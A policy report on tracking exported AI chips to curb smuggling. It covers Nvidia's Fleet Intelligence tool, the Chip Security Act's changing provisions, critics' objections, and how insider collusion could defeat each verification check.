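The best-known system in use for exported chips is Fleet Intelligence, which Jensen Huang described to senators. It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to assess whether chips are at their authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool was designed for more than catching smugglers. Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that Nvidia promoted it in May as a free, open-source service that let customers see all their GPUs, monitor the machines' health and verify the chips' integrity.

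Such usage reports could help an investigator even without the chips' exact location. A data center whose owner claims it runs 2,000 servers should produce heat, network traffic and a record of work. If the reports show hardly any activity for months, the investigator should ask why the owner bought the chips.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is a small number for a company of Nvidia's size, and smaller than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone.

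Voltgrid News notes that the announcement omitted when the requirement would begin, which chips it covered and what would happen to a customer that refused. According to an earlier report, cloud providers in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring program to qualify for official partner status (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Losing that status might matter to an established provider, but it would matter little to a front company that needed only one shipment.

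The larger weakness is that customers run the tool. Nvidia says it lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. This helps an honest operator answer an auditor's questions quickly, but a dishonest one could leave the tool uninstalled on some machines. Servers still in boxes send no data, so the tool would have collected nothing from the warehouse where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases.

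Missing data is therefore as important as suspicious data. Nvidia could compare its shipping records with the chips that have reported, list every machine that has never come online, and ask to see a random sample. Nvidia has not said whether it does this.

The software is free, but the checks still take up sellers' time. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new requirements were "another hurdle" and that customers who had already passed screening faced a further layer of compliance. He also said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval. A government or manufacturer could therefore get the tool widely adopted by tying approval to its use, but a dishonest seller could sign a promise to install it and then break that promise.

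### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act since May 15, 2025, when eight House members from both parties introduced it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reports that the original text required location verification on advanced chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

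The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the looser version's main provisions and compares them with the original. Rehman is a blogger with no legal experience, but the quoted text supports most of the criticism.

| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
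| Security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days; must verify location | Within one year; Commerce chooses among several kinds |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Commerce must | Commerce may, within two years of the assessment |

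If the March version became law in December 2026, the basic requirement might not apply until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms not until the end of 2030. These are the latest dates, so Commerce could move faster.

The choice of mechanism matters more than the dates. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, explains that facility inspections, company declarations or location signals from the chips could satisfy the bill. A declaration is just another company document, so if Commerce accepted declarations alone, the law would add little against an exporter whose own staff were lying.

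The bill's inspections are also weaker than they could be, because it calls for "periodic" audits, which could mean visits on a regular schedule. Rehman rightly argues that audits must be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because otherwise the operator has time to prepare. Inspectors should also choose at random which machines to check. The March version doesn't forbid either surprise visits or random selection, so Commerce could require both when it writes the rules.

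By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and China denounced the move (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to the plan, which needed only his approval (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

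Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good. But as of December 4, the leaders had not released the final text, neither chamber had voted on it, and the president still had to sign it. The final version may differ from the one the committee passed in March.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

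The claim that tracking is infeasible can be answered without Foster's recollection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that Nvidia has publicly called software-based location checks technically feasible and that prototypes already work on the H100. Nvidia has since announced that it will require such a tool for some customers.

The complaint that the technology is untested is fairer. A prototype on a few chips in cooperative data centers does not show how often the system would raise false alarms on a million chips, or how well it would resist a determined smuggler. Trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law takes effect. The Action Fund replies that nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. A sensible approach would be to start with the five countries where BIS sees a higher risk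 of diversion and use inspections to measure how often the electronic results are wrong.

Some security critics think tracking would make the chips less secure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that beacons and features that "call home" would give attackers something new to exploit. It also argues that operators could route location signals through other networks or switch them off.

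The point about rerouting applies mainly to systems that estimate a location from an internet address. In a delay-based check, a detour slows the reply, which can only make the chip look farther away. The check can still fail if someone has stolen the chip's key, and the Tech Times report relayed by Voltgrid News warns that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Switching the signal off works only if nobody investigates why the chip stopped replying.

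The concern about new vulnerabilities is harder to dismiss. The security of a chip that accepts new firmware already depends on whoever signs that firmware, and every added feature can contain mistakes. The bill's drafters tried to limit this risk. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the 2025 version excluded consumer hardware, required the commerce secretary to ensure that the mechanisms did not introduce exploitable weaknesses, and prohibited features that would disable a chip without due process. Supporters add that the bill allows on-site audits for data centers with no internet connection (Center for AI Safety Action Fund).

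Foster intends to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the license before the chip could connect. This could stop a smuggled chip from working, whereas a location check can only report it. But a mistake or a stolen key could also shut down a lawful data center, so the security critics would have a much stronger case against such a system.

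The most serious objection is that a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Delay measurements would be the same in both cases. Location checks can still be useful against smuggling, where the chip itself moves, but they cannot enforce the November 2026 limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies. For that, BIS would need customer records, payment records or some independent measure of who ran what.

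### The people each check still depends on

All of these checks still require trust, but in other people instead of the salesperson who fills in a form, and some of those people work for the same company. The table lists the people who could defeat each check and a way to limit their power.

| Check | Who must still be honest | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspection with the power on | Whoever draws the sample and reports the result | Inspectors draw it on arrival, from the manufacturer's shipping records |
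| Electronic identity | Staff who register chips and guard the signing keys | Two people from different departments approve any change |
| Signal delay | Operators of the landmarks and authors of the firmware | Separate organizations run the landmarks; outside experts examine the code |
| Fleet Intelligence | The customer's staff, who install it, and Nvidia's, who read the results | Missing machines automatically go on the inspection list |

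Registration deserves more attention than it usually gets. If a clerk records a chip under the wrong buyer when it is sold, later checks will reach the wrong conclusion even though every signature is genuine. The people who register chips should therefore not earn commissions on selling them, and there should be a second record to compare against, such as the factory's packing data.

Companies can apply the same separation to their own reviews. In the Keelung case, the Nvidia manager accused of helping the buyer also vouched for the site visit. If Nvidia's compliance team had chosen someone from another office to make the visit, the manager would have needed a second accomplice. At Super Micro, a co-founder and a manager allegedly got holds on shipments lifted. A rule that only the compliance team could lift a hold would have helped, as long as the sales side could not fire that team's members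 or set their pay.

The rule would need to give staff a way around senior management when the pressure comes from the top, as it did at Toshiba Machine. Nvidia created one on November 17, 2026, when it set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its trade compliance team was to report directly to the committee, and to the interim chief executive on day-to-day matters. The committee can hire outside experts and will hold some of its meetings without management.

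Two weeks later, after Huang's return, the company said its new chief compliance officer would report to the chief executive and the board. Bonifacic's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that the role was originally meant to answer to a board committee. The change isn't necessarily a step backward, because a compliance officer without access to the chief executive may struggle to get anything done. But Nvidia has not said whether the officer can go to the committee alone, or whether the chief executive can dismiss the officer without the committee's consent.

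The committee is only required to meet once a quarter, but prosecutors say $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China in about three weeks. The compliance team therefore needs the power to stop a shipment on its own and explain the decision to the board afterwards.

Someone also has to act on the alerts. The March version of the Chip Security Act would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips failed to respond each month for ordinary reasons such as maintenance, BIS would receive up to 1,000 reports a month. An office with a few hundred employees could easily start dismissing them as false alarms.

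Even a clear alert can go unanswered if the wrong person controls the response. Former officials say chip investigations at the Commerce Department stalled this way in 2025. Sending the same alerts to the Justice Department would reduce this risk, because officials in both departments would have to ignore an alert for it to go unanswered.
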